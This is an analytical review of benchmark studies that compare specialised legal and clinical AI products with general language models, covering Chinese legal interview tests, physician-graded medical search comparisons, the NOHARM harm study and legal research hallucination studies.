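*Ready Jurist One* (Jia, Yue and colleagues, 2025) compares legal and general models that are closer in size. Its benchmark, J1-ENVS, tests 17 models in simulated Chinese legal settings, from answering a member of the public to running a trial. Two of the models, LawLLM 13B and Chatlaw2 7B, are specialised for law.

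In the first setting below, a member of the public asks general legal questions. In the consultation, the person asks about a specific incident, and the model has to find out the background. In the last, the model interviews a plaintiff and drafts a formal complaint for the court. The scores are out of 100, and those for the first two settings cover only open-ended questions:

| Model | Type | General questions | Consultation | Content of complaint |
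|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawLLM 13B | legal | 47.3 | 20.8 | 2.9 |
| Chatlaw2 7B | legal | 53.1 | 25.0 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | general | 62.8 | 44.3 | 89.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | general | 42.0 | 19.2 | 84.1 |
| GLM-4 9B | general | 54.9 | 32.4 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | general | 57.1 | 36.9 | 72.7 |
| InternLM3 8B | general | 55.3 | 42.4 | 72.2 |
| Ministral 8B | general | 37.6 | 14.5 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | general | 54.9 | 31.3 | 81.4 |

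Qwen2.5 7B is as small as Chatlaw2 but beat both legal models in all three settings, so size cannot explain why the legal models did badly here. The legal models did outscore Gemma and Ministral in the consultation, perhaps because those two come from Western companies and are weaker on Chinese law. The general models that beat the legal models in the consultation all come from Chinese developers.

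A legal model can fail at an interview by not ending it. In the drafting task, LawLLM used an average of 20.0 turns, the maximum, so it apparently never ended the interview on its own. Qwen2.5 7B took 5.6 turns. Chatlaw2 took a normal 6.7 turns but still produced a poor complaint, so it must have failed for some other reason.

Jia and colleagues say the legal models have legal knowledge but lack the ability to interact. The scores partly fit this explanation. LawLLM scored 26.5 points lower in the consultation than on the general questions, and Chatlaw2 scored 28.1 points lower, while the seven general models in the table dropped by 13 to 24 points. But the two settings use different questions, so the drop does not measure interaction alone. The legal models also scored slightly lower than the Chinese general models on the general questions, which suggests they knew somewhat less law too.

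The age of the legal models is another likely cause. The papers describing the two models date from 2023 and 2024, and Qwen3 came out in 2025. J1-ENVS does not include the base models of LawLLM and Chatlaw2, so its results cannot separate the effect of legal training from that of an older base. The general models it tested are now old as well, and the best of them were GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

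### LexPilot

LexPilot, published in October 2026, compares newer models and reports the best result for a legal model in these tests. Zhang and colleagues took 432 Chinese civil judgments, 12 for each of 36 common kinds of dispute, and used a language model to write two consultations for each judgment. The complete version contains the facts needed to judge the case, and the incomplete version leaves out details that could decide it. Both have the same number of turns, and legal experts corrected them.

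The benchmark has three tasks:

- **Spotting missing facts.** The model reads a consultation and either predicts the verdict or asks a question. It should ask only when the consultation is incomplete.
- **Asking a useful question.** The researchers tell the model that something is missing and give it two attempts. It passes if at least one question is relevant to the dispute and the case file contains an answer.
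- **Predicting the verdict.** For each of the plaintiff's claims, the model predicts whether the court supported it, partly supported it or dismissed it.

Like the study of contract classification, the first task uses macro-F1. The two categories are complete and incomplete consultations. LegalOne correctly classified 59% of the complete consultations and 77% of the incomplete ones. Given 100 of each, it would label 118 as incomplete, 77 of them correctly. For incomplete consultations, its precision is therefore 0.65 and its recall 0.77, which gives an F1 of 0.71. The same calculation gives 0.65 for complete consultations. The macro-F1, which averages the two scores before rounding, is 0.677.

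The verdict task uses quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more than small ones. If the verdicts are numbered 0 for dismissed, 1 for partly supported and 2 for supported, the score is

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of claims on which the court decided $i$ and the model predicted $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if the predictions were unrelated to the verdicts. If the court dismissed a claim, predicting full support is therefore penalised four times as heavily as predicting partial support. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than chance scores about 0.

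The results, averaged over five runs, were:

| Model | Type | Spotting missing facts | Useful question | Verdict without asking | Verdict after asking | Verdict with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | general, closed | 0.721 | 74.2% | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | general, closed | 0.707 | 73.4% | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | general, closed | 0.704 | 68.9% | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.592 |
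| LegalOne-8B | legal | 0.677 | 61.7% | 0.337 | 0.366 | 0.492 |
| GLM-5.3 | general, open | 0.650 | 69.2% | 0.382 | 0.436 | 0.553 |
| Kimi-K3 | general, open | 0.640 | 66.2% | 0.321 | 0.369 | 0.484 |
| MiniMax-M3 | general, open | 0.633 | 61.1% | 0.381 | 0.369 | 0.518 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | general, open | 0.615 | 66.4% | 0.350 | 0.398 | 0.504 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | general, open | 0.596 | 67.9% | 0.348 | 0.386 | 0.469 |
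| LawLLM-7B | legal | 0.419 | 39.2% | 0.161 | 0.153 | 0.218 |

LegalOne was better at spotting missing facts than all five open general models and trailed only the three closed ones, which is impressive for a model with 8 billion parameters. It did not achieve this by always asking for more information. GLM-5.3 identified slightly more of the incomplete consultations (78%), but it asked unnecessary questions more often when the consultation was complete.

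LawLLM scored below 0.5, the score expected from random guessing. Two legal models for the same country can therefore score at opposite ends of the range, so the label "legal model" is a poor predictor of how well a model will do.

LegalOne detected that information was missing more reliably than it identified what to ask for. It scored 61.7% for useful questions, which placed it eighth of the ten models, just ahead of MiniMax-M3.

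### How much the questions helped

The last three columns show how far each model's questions made up for the missing facts. In the middle one, the model could ask for up to three rounds while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash answered as the client. If $D$ is the verdict score without asking, $A$ the score after asking and $F$ the score with all the facts, the share of the loss that a model recovers is

$$\frac{A - D}{F - D}$$

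By questioning the client, LegalOne recovered 0.029 of a possible 0.155, or about 19%, while Claude Opus 5 recovered about 40%. The other general models recovered 26% to 32%, except MiniMax-M3. Both MiniMax-M3 and LawLLM did slightly worse after asking than before. When given all the facts, LegalOne scored about the same as Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, so it seems to know enough law to compete with them, but it gained less from asking questions.

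Poor questions can lower a model's verdict score. In a separate experiment, the researchers arranged conversations in which the three closed models either obtained the missing facts or asked about other things. Claude's score rose from 0.431 to 0.557 when it obtained the facts and fell to 0.386 when it asked about other things. The scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini rose and fell in the same way. This may explain why LawLLM and MiniMax-M3, which asked the fewest useful questions, did not benefit from asking.

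A model's score can depend heavily on the interview. In family disputes, LegalOne scored 0.739 with all the facts, marginally the best of the ten models, but 0.449 when it had to ask for them. GPT-5.6 Sol fell less, from 0.737 to 0.595, while Claude also fell sharply, from 0.733 to 0.498. These figures come from only 60 cases, and groups this small can produce odd results. In personal injury and similar disputes, for example, LegalOne scored higher after asking (0.332) than with all the facts (0.222), which is hard to explain except by chance.

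LexPilot's simulated client is also very helpful. Legal experts found that it gave a correct and sufficient answer to 94% of direct questions and 92% of indirect ones. Claude's verdict score fell from 0.518 to 0.478 when the client was vague at first, and to 0.450 when the client first gave incomplete or mistaken information and corrected it a turn later. Real clients may never make such corrections. The researchers tested only the three closed models with these less helpful clients, so it is unclear whether LegalOne would lose more.

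### How LegalOne's training fits both results

LegalOne came last in one test and fourth of ten on part of another, and its training helps to explain why. Li and colleagues report that it was built on the base version of Qwen3, so it had to learn to hold a conversation during its later training.

LegalOne's 500,000 fine-tuning examples included questions that a language model generated in the roles of litigants, lawyers and judges. They also included real queries from legal advice websites, in which ordinary people described their problems vaguely. This may have helped LegalOne detect when a client's story was incomplete. Other examples trained it to reason from the facts through the applicable rules to a conclusion, a method that tends to reveal when a required fact is missing.

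The reinforcement learning used five tasks: reciting statutes, finding the statutes that apply to a set of facts, answering questions with 16 options, predicting judgments and drafting legal documents. Predicting judgments is very similar to LexPilot's verdict task, but none of the five tasks involves interviewing a client.

Li and colleagues took care to limit forgetting, but their method protects general language more directly than it protects conversation. Text that the base model already predicts well serves as an anchor. If $\alpha$ is the current learning rate as a fraction of its peak, the anchor's share of the training text is

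$$\frac{0.2\,e^{5(1-\alpha)}}{0.2\,e^{5(1-\alpha)} + 0.8}$$

About 97% of the text is familiar at the start, when $\alpha$ is close to 0, but the share falls to 20% when the learning rate peaks. In a preliminary experiment with a much smaller model, the researchers measured forgetting by how well the model still predicted Chinese Wikipedia. This measure would not show whether a model had become worse at keeping to a strict reply format or conducting a long interview.

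DLawBench also demands more work from the model than LexPilot. LexPilot gives the model a conversation of about six turns that lacks only the decisive details. The model replies in ordinary Chinese, and if it has not predicted a verdict after three rounds of questions, a new prompt instructs it to do so. In DLawBench, the model starts from an opening statement, has to plan the interview itself and must keep to the required format until it submits a full memo.

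The LexPilot and DLawBench results for questioning are compatible, since LegalOne can often ask one good question but does not seem able to ask several. LexPilot requires only one useful question, and LegalOne asked at least one in 61.7% of consultations. DLawBench lists an average of 6.6 recommended questions for each Chinese case, and LegalOne asked about 15% of them, or roughly one per case. GPT-5.5 asked about four.

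Overlap between LegalOne's training data and LexPilot is a less convincing explanation. LegalOne was trained on Chinese court judgments, which may include some of the cases in LexPilot. But the Chinese cases in DLawBench come from the same public database, and LegalOne still came last on them.

Size alone also seems less likely to explain DLawBench's result, because on LexPilot LegalOne kept up with general models that are probably many times larger. Size may still matter more in a long interview than in spotting a single gap. Testing Qwen3 8B on both benchmarks would help to separate these explanations, but neither includes it.

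### How far the results apply outside China

Most of this evidence concerns Chinese law. J1-ENVS and LexPilot cover only Chinese law, and Chinese cases make up 57% of DLawBench. All the legal models in the three tests were built for Chinese law. LegalOne's poor score on US cases therefore shows how a Chinese legal model performs outside Chinese law, and gives almost no evidence of how a model trained on American law, such as Thomson, would interview an American client.

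DLawBench's US cases may also favour frontier models. More of them come from the Supreme Court than from any other level of court, and one concerns a well-known dispute over police failing to enforce a restraining order. A large model that learned about such a case in training could recognise it from a few details and recall the decision. That would not help most real clients, because no court has ruled on their disputes.

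LexPilot warns that its results may not carry over to criminal law or to common-law countries, where earlier court decisions play a larger role. It also used judgments that state the disputed points explicitly, which made it fairly clear what a good question should ask about. Before a case reaches court, a lawyer has to work that out from the client's story. Commercial legal research tools mostly serve lawyers who have already done some of this work, so their users are likely to leave out fewer important facts than the public.

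## Clinical and legal search products tested on professionals' questions

Doctors and lawyers usually turn to a search product after they have worked out what to ask, so tests of these products leave out much of the interviewing that a patient or client needs. People on both sides of the dispute still cite the results, although the makers seldom disclose which models they use or how they trained them. Journalists also describe OpenEvidence differently. Spichak calls it a language model trained on medical literature, while Palmer (2026) explains in the STAT News article *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* that tools of this kind usually base their answers on guidelines and research they look up.

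Suppose a search product scores 80 on a test and a general model scores 70. Better documents or better instructions to the underlying model could account for the whole difference. Medical fine-tuning might even have lowered the product's score by 5 points while the documents raised it by 15. Usually only the maker can separate these effects, by running the product with and without the specialised weights. A loss is just as hard to interpret, because a search that returns the wrong documents can mislead a good model.

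A win therefore shows a hospital that the product as a whole works well on that kind of question, but it is very weak evidence about the effect of fine-tuning.

### The NYU Langone study

On 12 June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a comparison by Eric Oermann of NYU Langone Health and colleagues. They tested two search products for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, against three general models. The first two tests used 500 exam questions from MedQA and 500 HealthBench items. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives these scores:

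| System | Type | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | general | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | general | 94.2 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | general | 90.2 | 77 |
| OpenEvidence | search product | 89.6 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | search product | 88.4 | 61.3 |

Claude beat OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500 on the exam questions. The gap on HealthBench is much larger, at least 14 points. Three language models graded the HealthBench answers, and their scores seem too high. Baichuan reported a HealthBench score of only 63.3 for GPT-5.2, so the NYU figures are probably not comparable with scores from other papers.

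According to Spichak, the researchers added a third test after peer reviewers objected to the public benchmarks. It used 100 questions that NYU physicians had asked the hospital's internal version of GPT. Three physicians from a group of 12 rated each answer for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety without knowing which system had written it. The general models did better than the search products on average and on most individual questions. The search products did about as well as the AI summary that Google shows above its search results.

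This third test is the most relevant to doctors because the questions were real. Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, who did not take part in the study, both found it the most compelling part.

### The companies' objections

OpenEvidence's main complaint was contamination. MedQA and HealthBench are public, so a general model may have seen the answers during training. Kucharski reports in *Benchmark bickering* that the company entered common benchmark questions into other models to make this point. Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's founder, told Palmer that the company had chosen not to train on such material. Contamination could well have raised the general models' scores on the first two tests, but it cannot explain the results of the third, whose questions were never public.

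Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of the company that owns UpToDate, objected that models grading HealthBench answers "tend to reward family resemblance". His concern is reasonable for the second test but doesn't apply to the third, which physicians graded.

The companies also criticised the third test. OpenEvidence said the researchers had not explained how they chose the questions, and UpToDate said the sample was small and nobody could reproduce the result. The complaint is fair, because the researchers published their rubric and some sample questions but not the full set, so outsiders cannot check whether the 100 questions happened to suit general models.

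OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for access to its system to power their own medical AI, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. It asked the journal to retract the study and apologise. Oermann replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed relevant interests as the hospital and the journal required. The team had first submitted the paper on 1 December 2025.

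The researchers recommend that hospitals develop their own models, so an interest in such a project would be relevant to judging their advice. That interest could also have influenced their choice of questions, but it could not easily have influenced physicians who did not know which system produced each answer.

The researchers must have tested at least one general model after they first submitted the paper, because Vals AI's *LegalBench* page dates the preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro to February 2026. If they collected the search products' answers earlier, the general models had the advantage of a few more months' development.

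### OpenEvidence's questions and 149 physicians

Palmer reports that three days after the NYU paper came out, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison. The group posted its results less than two weeks later in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026). The study used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence in one week of June. One question was what size distinguishes a lung nodule from a mass, and another was how soon after delivery to repeat a blood sugar test in a patient with prediabetes.

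A group of 149 practising US physicians in 36 states graded answers to questions from their own specialty. For each question, the survey software randomly picked two of four systems (OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) and showed their answers side by side in the same format. Physicians said which answer was better, and by how much, on five dimensions. The main results come from the two thirds of physicians who saw only the text of the answers. The rest also saw the citations.

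The main measure is the win difference. For systems $A$ and $B$, it is

$$\Delta_{A,B} = P(A \succ B) - P(B \succ A)$$

where $P(A \succ B)$ is the share of comparisons in which physicians preferred $A$. For example, they rated OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and less accurate in 14.7%, and called the rest a tie. The win difference is 30.3 points. A system's overall score is the average of its win differences against its three rivals:

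| Dimension | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical usefulness | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Quality of sources | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |
| Ease of checking | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |

Each row adds up to about zero because one system's win is another's loss, so the +24.7 measures how often physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answers. It does not mean that 24.7% more of its answers were correct.

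Most of the preferences on accuracy were also mild. When Feng and colleagues counted only answers that physicians called "much better", OpenEvidence's accuracy score fell from +24.7 to +9.6. That was still the highest score, but Claude's was +2.8 and the margins of error overlapped.

OpenEvidence's largest lead was for source quality, although the graders who gave those ratings could not see citations. They may have relied on guidelines named in the text, or a good general impression may have raised all five ratings. Among the physicians who did see citations, OpenEvidence's accuracy score was even higher, at +35.7. The researchers treated this group separately because citations can make an answer more convincing and can also reveal which product wrote it.

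Length explains much of GPT-5.5's poor result. Its answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons, and physicians tended to prefer longer answers. When GPT-5.5's answer was longer, its accuracy score was +2.1. But OpenEvidence scored +17.2 for accuracy even when its answer was shorter, so length does not explain its win.

### How far OpenEvidence's role matters

OpenEvidence supplied the questions, helped to plan the data collection, emailed the survey and paid the physicians who completed it. None of the researchers has a link to the company. They set their analysis plan in advance, and the statistician did not know which system was which. They also released the questions, answers and ratings, so anyone can check whether the preferred answers were more accurate. These precautions make it unlikely that the company distorted the analysis, but they cannot correct for any bias in the questions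 and graders it supplied.

OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. Such a low response rate would make an opinion poll about OpenEvidence unreliable, but it is less of a problem in a blinded comparison, because physicians who like the product must recognise its answers to favour them. Regular users may recognise them without realising it. OpenEvidence scored +33.8 for accuracy among physicians with an account and +22.6 among those without one. Familiarity therefore seems to help, but OpenEvidence also won among physicians without accounts. Those physicians had still chosen to answer a survey from OpenEvidence, so they may not be typical of non-users.

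The source of the questions is a more serious problem. Doctors probably bring OpenEvidence the questions it answers well and take others elsewhere, as Rodman does with difficult cases. The company can also tune its product to the questions it receives. To check this, the researchers gave physicians 187 questions from HealthBench. OpenEvidence's accuracy score fell to +14.1 but remained the highest. These advantages may therefore account for some of its lead, though probably not all of it.

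The researchers also excluded every question physicians asked partway through a conversation. This makes answers easier to compare, but it removes the exchanges in which a doctor adds a missing fact or challenges the first reply. The result therefore applies to looking things up and gives almost no evidence about which system would do better over several turns.

The general models also received little instruction beyond each question, although they could search the web, whereas OpenEvidence's product presumably includes instructions written for doctors. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that better prompts might have improved the general models. They attribute the product's success to engineering and customisation, and do not claim that fine-tuning was responsible.

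### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies differ in nearly every part of their design:

| Part of the design | NYU Langone | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' questions | 100, put to the hospital's own version of GPT | 620, put to OpenEvidence |
| Physician graders | 12, at one institution | 149, matched to questions by specialty |
| Scoring by physicians | each answer alone, on a four-point scale | two answers side by side |
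| Grading of HealthBench answers | three language models | physicians |
| Access to OpenEvidence | by hand, one question at a time | automated |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |

In each study, the kind of tool that did better had an advantage, because the questions came from people who had already chosen to use that kind. Oermann told Palmer that the NYU questions were short and those in the other study far longer. That is hard to reconcile with the 20 sample questions that Feng and colleagues print, none of which is longer than a sentence.

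Both studies used HealthBench but reached opposite results, so the questions cannot be the whole explanation. OpenEvidence scored at least 14 points below every general model when language models graded the answers, but ranked above all of them when physicians compared the answers. The studies used different samples of HealthBench and different versions of some systems, but the grading method probably mattered a good deal. HealthBench includes many questions from the public, and answers score higher under its rubrics when they suit the person asking. Physicians comparing two answers may prefer the one that would be more useful to a physician.

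Feng and colleagues tested model judges directly by asking the three general models to grade the same pairs of answers as the physicians. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair at a time. Four systems form six pairs, so

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked the opposite way}}{6}$$

A judge that agrees with the physicians on five pairs and disagrees on one scores (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Averaged over the five dimensions, Gemini scored 0.47, Claude 0.27 and GPT-5.5 −0.20. GPT-5.5 disagreed with the physicians more often than it agreed, largely because it favoured its own answers, especially for accuracy and clinical usefulness. Combining the three judges did not solve the problem, as the panel scored −0.07.

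This only partly supports Bonis's complaint. The model judges generally ranked OpenEvidence first, as the physicians did, and the models' self-preference mainly affected the order of the other systems. If models can rank OpenEvidence first when they compare answers directly, favouritism alone is unlikely to explain why it did so badly on HealthBench in the NYU study.

Models used as judges agree much better on narrow questions, such as whether an answer mentions a particular test, than on overall scores. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites an experiment by Nasser in which different models' overall scores for the same answers had an agreement of 0.042, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

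Physicians are also an imperfect standard. When they compared the same pair of answers, their agreement on a similar scale was 0.23 to 0.38 for four of the dimensions and only 0.09 for ease of checking. Feng and colleagues describe most of these values as moderate to high, but researchers usually call agreement in that range fair at best. With over a thousand comparisons, the study can still detect a consistent preference.

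### NOHARM

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, studied how often a system's advice could seriously harm a patient. In the first version of their study, from December 2025, search products and general models performed almost equally well. AMBOSS's search product, LiSA, ranked first with 62.3%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 59.9%, Glass Health with 59.0% and GPT-5 with 58.3%, as reported in ICT&Health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions*. Gemini 2.5 Flash made 11.8 severe errors per 100 cases and LiSA made 11.9, according to PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors*.

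The search products did much better in the enlarged July 2026 version. Palmer reports that products from OpenEvidence, Doximity, AMBOSS and Glass Health made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for 20 recent language models. The two versions report different overall measures, so comparing their scores does not show how much any product improved.

The benchmark starts from 100 real requests that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford, rewritten to protect patients' privacy. Each case has ten variants with changes that should not affect the advice. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an infusion of a cancer drug and wants to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested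 giving the next dose more slowly, with preventive medicines, which would have risked a worse reaction.

Three physicians rated each possible action from 1, if doing it could cause severe harm, to 9, if omitting it could. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed. The overall score is an F1, which combines precision and recall, with mild, moderate and severe items weighted 1, 8 and 24. If a case calls for one action of each kind, an answer that omits only the mild one has a recall of 32/33, or 97%, while one that omits only the severe one has a recall of 9/33, or 27%. AMBOSS reports that LiSA had the highest overall score, 86.15%, and the lowest rate of severe errors. The differences in severe errors among the four products were small enough to be due to chance.

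NOHARM avoids several weaknesses of the other two studies. Its cases came from neither a general chatbot nor a search product, and the researchers kept 70% of them private. To see what contamination would look like, they fine-tuned a small MedGemma model on the public cases. The model then scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones, a pattern no competing system showed. The experiment also showed that a specialised model can learn a test without learning to give better advice.

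A grader built on Google's general models marked the answers, which might have favoured general models, but the search products still scored higher. The grader agreed with physicians' verdicts on individual actions about as closely as physicians agreed with one another (0.80 against 0.78). Several of the researchers, including Rodman, have consulted for Google, which makes a result against Google's models a little more credible.

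In NOHARM, the clinical products scored lower when researchers typed in cases by hand than when they used an automated connection, wherever they could compare the two. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two rounds of testing took place at slightly different times. The NYU researchers also typed in their questions, so they may have underestimated what OpenEvidence can do. But most doctors type their questions too, so a score from an automated connection may overstate how well the products work for them.

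Part of the search products' advantage probably comes from their instructions. When the researchers asked for complete recommendations, the general models improved and the search products got worse, perhaps because their own instructions already covered this. The search products still led as a group under every prompt the researchers tried, so instructions may not explain the whole gap. More than 80% of severe errors were omissions, and the grader often marked advice as missing when an answer only implied it. This favours products that spell everything out, although a penalty for long answers barely changed the ranking.

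Like the other two studies, NOHARM tests a single reply. Its latest results also come from May and June 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

Doctors may not give good advice even when they use a system that scores well on its own. In a randomised part of the study, 101 physicians wrote treatment plans with and without AI. Those who could use GPT-5.4 did better than those with conventional resources, but they often left out its good suggestions and still scored below many AI systems working alone. Members of the public in Bean and colleagues' trial similarly ignored relevant conditions that a model had mentioned.

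### Citations and companies' own tests

Doctors value search products partly for their references. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) checked all 4,979 citations in OpenEvidence's answers to 150 prompts and could not confirm that any was invented. They did not check whether the cited papers supported the answers.

Companies' own comparisons need particular care. Ravichandran and colleagues report that their search product, DR. INFO, scored 0.68 on the hard subset of HealthBench, compared with 0.46 for GPT-5. They raised DR. INFO's negative scores to zero before averaging, but they took GPT-5's score from published results, and OpenAI seems to average first. OpenAI published a score of 0.0 for GPT-4o, which would have been higher if negative scores had been raised to zero first and even one answer had scored above zero.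 DR. INFO's scoring method is therefore more generous, so its lead is probably smaller than 0.22.

### Legal research tools and invented law

Legal search products have a weaker record. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put more than 200 legal questions to three of these products and to GPT-4, a general model from 2023. Some of the companies had advertised their products as nearly free of hallucinations. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it.

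The products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. In one answer, Westlaw's tool invented a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. In another, Lexis+ AI applied an abortion law standard that the Supreme Court had overruled.

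The products could search a legal library, which may fully explain their advantage over GPT-4 without any contribution from specialised weights. The study also shows that a library is not enough, because text that looks relevant may come from the wrong state or period, and a model may follow a general rule it learned in training even when the retrieved document contains an exception. Legal fine-tuning could plausibly help models apply such exceptions, but the study did not test this.

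Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, later tested newer features of Westlaw and Lexis that compare the laws of all 50 US states. They used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, based on tables that government lawyers spend over six months a year compiling. Some of the results were:

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "yes" every time | 50% | 50% | 100% |
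| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| Ordinary search with a general model | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Westlaw's tool answered "yes" far too often, and Lexis's missed most of the laws it should have found. A general model with ordinary document search did better than both, though only slightly better than Lexis's tool. The comparison was a little unfair to Westlaw because the researchers had to shorten the background to each question to fit its tool's 300-character limit.

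STARA, the winner, is a research tool that some of the researchers helped to build. They found that many of its apparent errors were omissions by the government lawyers, and correcting these raised its accuracy to 92%. The fair figure to compare with the commercial products is the original 83%, because the researchers did not make the same corrections for those products. STARA groups each provision with its definitions and cross-references before a language model reads it. The researchers credit this preparation for its performance, so STARA is a good example of a specialised product that can win without relying on specialised weights.

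### ChatGPT against three legal products

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that studies of legal AI measure different tasks, and that each covers particular tools at one point in time. Vals AI's most recent report comparing a general chatbot with legal products, *VLAIR* (2025), is more than a year old. It compared ChatGPT with Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage on 200 US legal research questions from law firms. Vals AI collected the answers in July 2025, before the release of GPT-5. Lawyers and law librarians graded them without knowing who had written them, and a group of practising lawyers answered the same questions without AI.

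Accuracy made up 50% of the overall score, the quality of cited sources 40%, and clarity and presentation 10%. All four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, ahead of the lawyers at 69%. The legal products scored higher overall than ChatGPT, although their average accuracy was the same, at 80%. Their lead came mainly from sources, where they averaged 6 points more, adding 2.4 points to the overall score. This advantage seems to come from legal databases rather than from training models on law, although Counsel Stack, which came first, does offer specialised models.

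ChatGPT did better than the legal products at finding very recent information, because it could search the open web. It also did equally well whether a question involved one jurisdiction or several, while nearly all the other participants did much worse on the 14 multi-jurisdiction questions. All the AI products struggled with a question about whether a "sponsor" had sold through an unlicensed "broker" in California. Some of them thought it was about property, but the lawyers recognised the terms from financial investment and scored 100%.

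The Vals AI report probably overstates how well legal products perform as a group. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that none of the market leaders appears in it. Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication, and according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major company took part and then withheld its results. A company with a good score has little reason to withhold it. Some participants are also Vals AI customers, and the evaluation allowed no follow-up questions.

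In November 2026, Vals AI reported on 23 AI models that might advise people with civil legal problems. According to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026), the models explained the law better than they directed people to local help, meeting only 30% to 50% of the criteria for local referrals. A legal database would not necessarily fix this, since a tenant facing eviction may need the address of a nearby legal aid office more than a citation.

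General and legal products have also become harder to distinguish since the 2025 report. Ambrogi (2026) reports in *Yesterday Came OpenAI’s Launch Into Legal* that OpenAI launched Astra for Law with 26 plugins from legal technology companies, including Harvey and Thomson Reuters. If those plugins give a general model access to the same legal sources, legal products could lose most of the advantage they had over ChatGPT in 2025.
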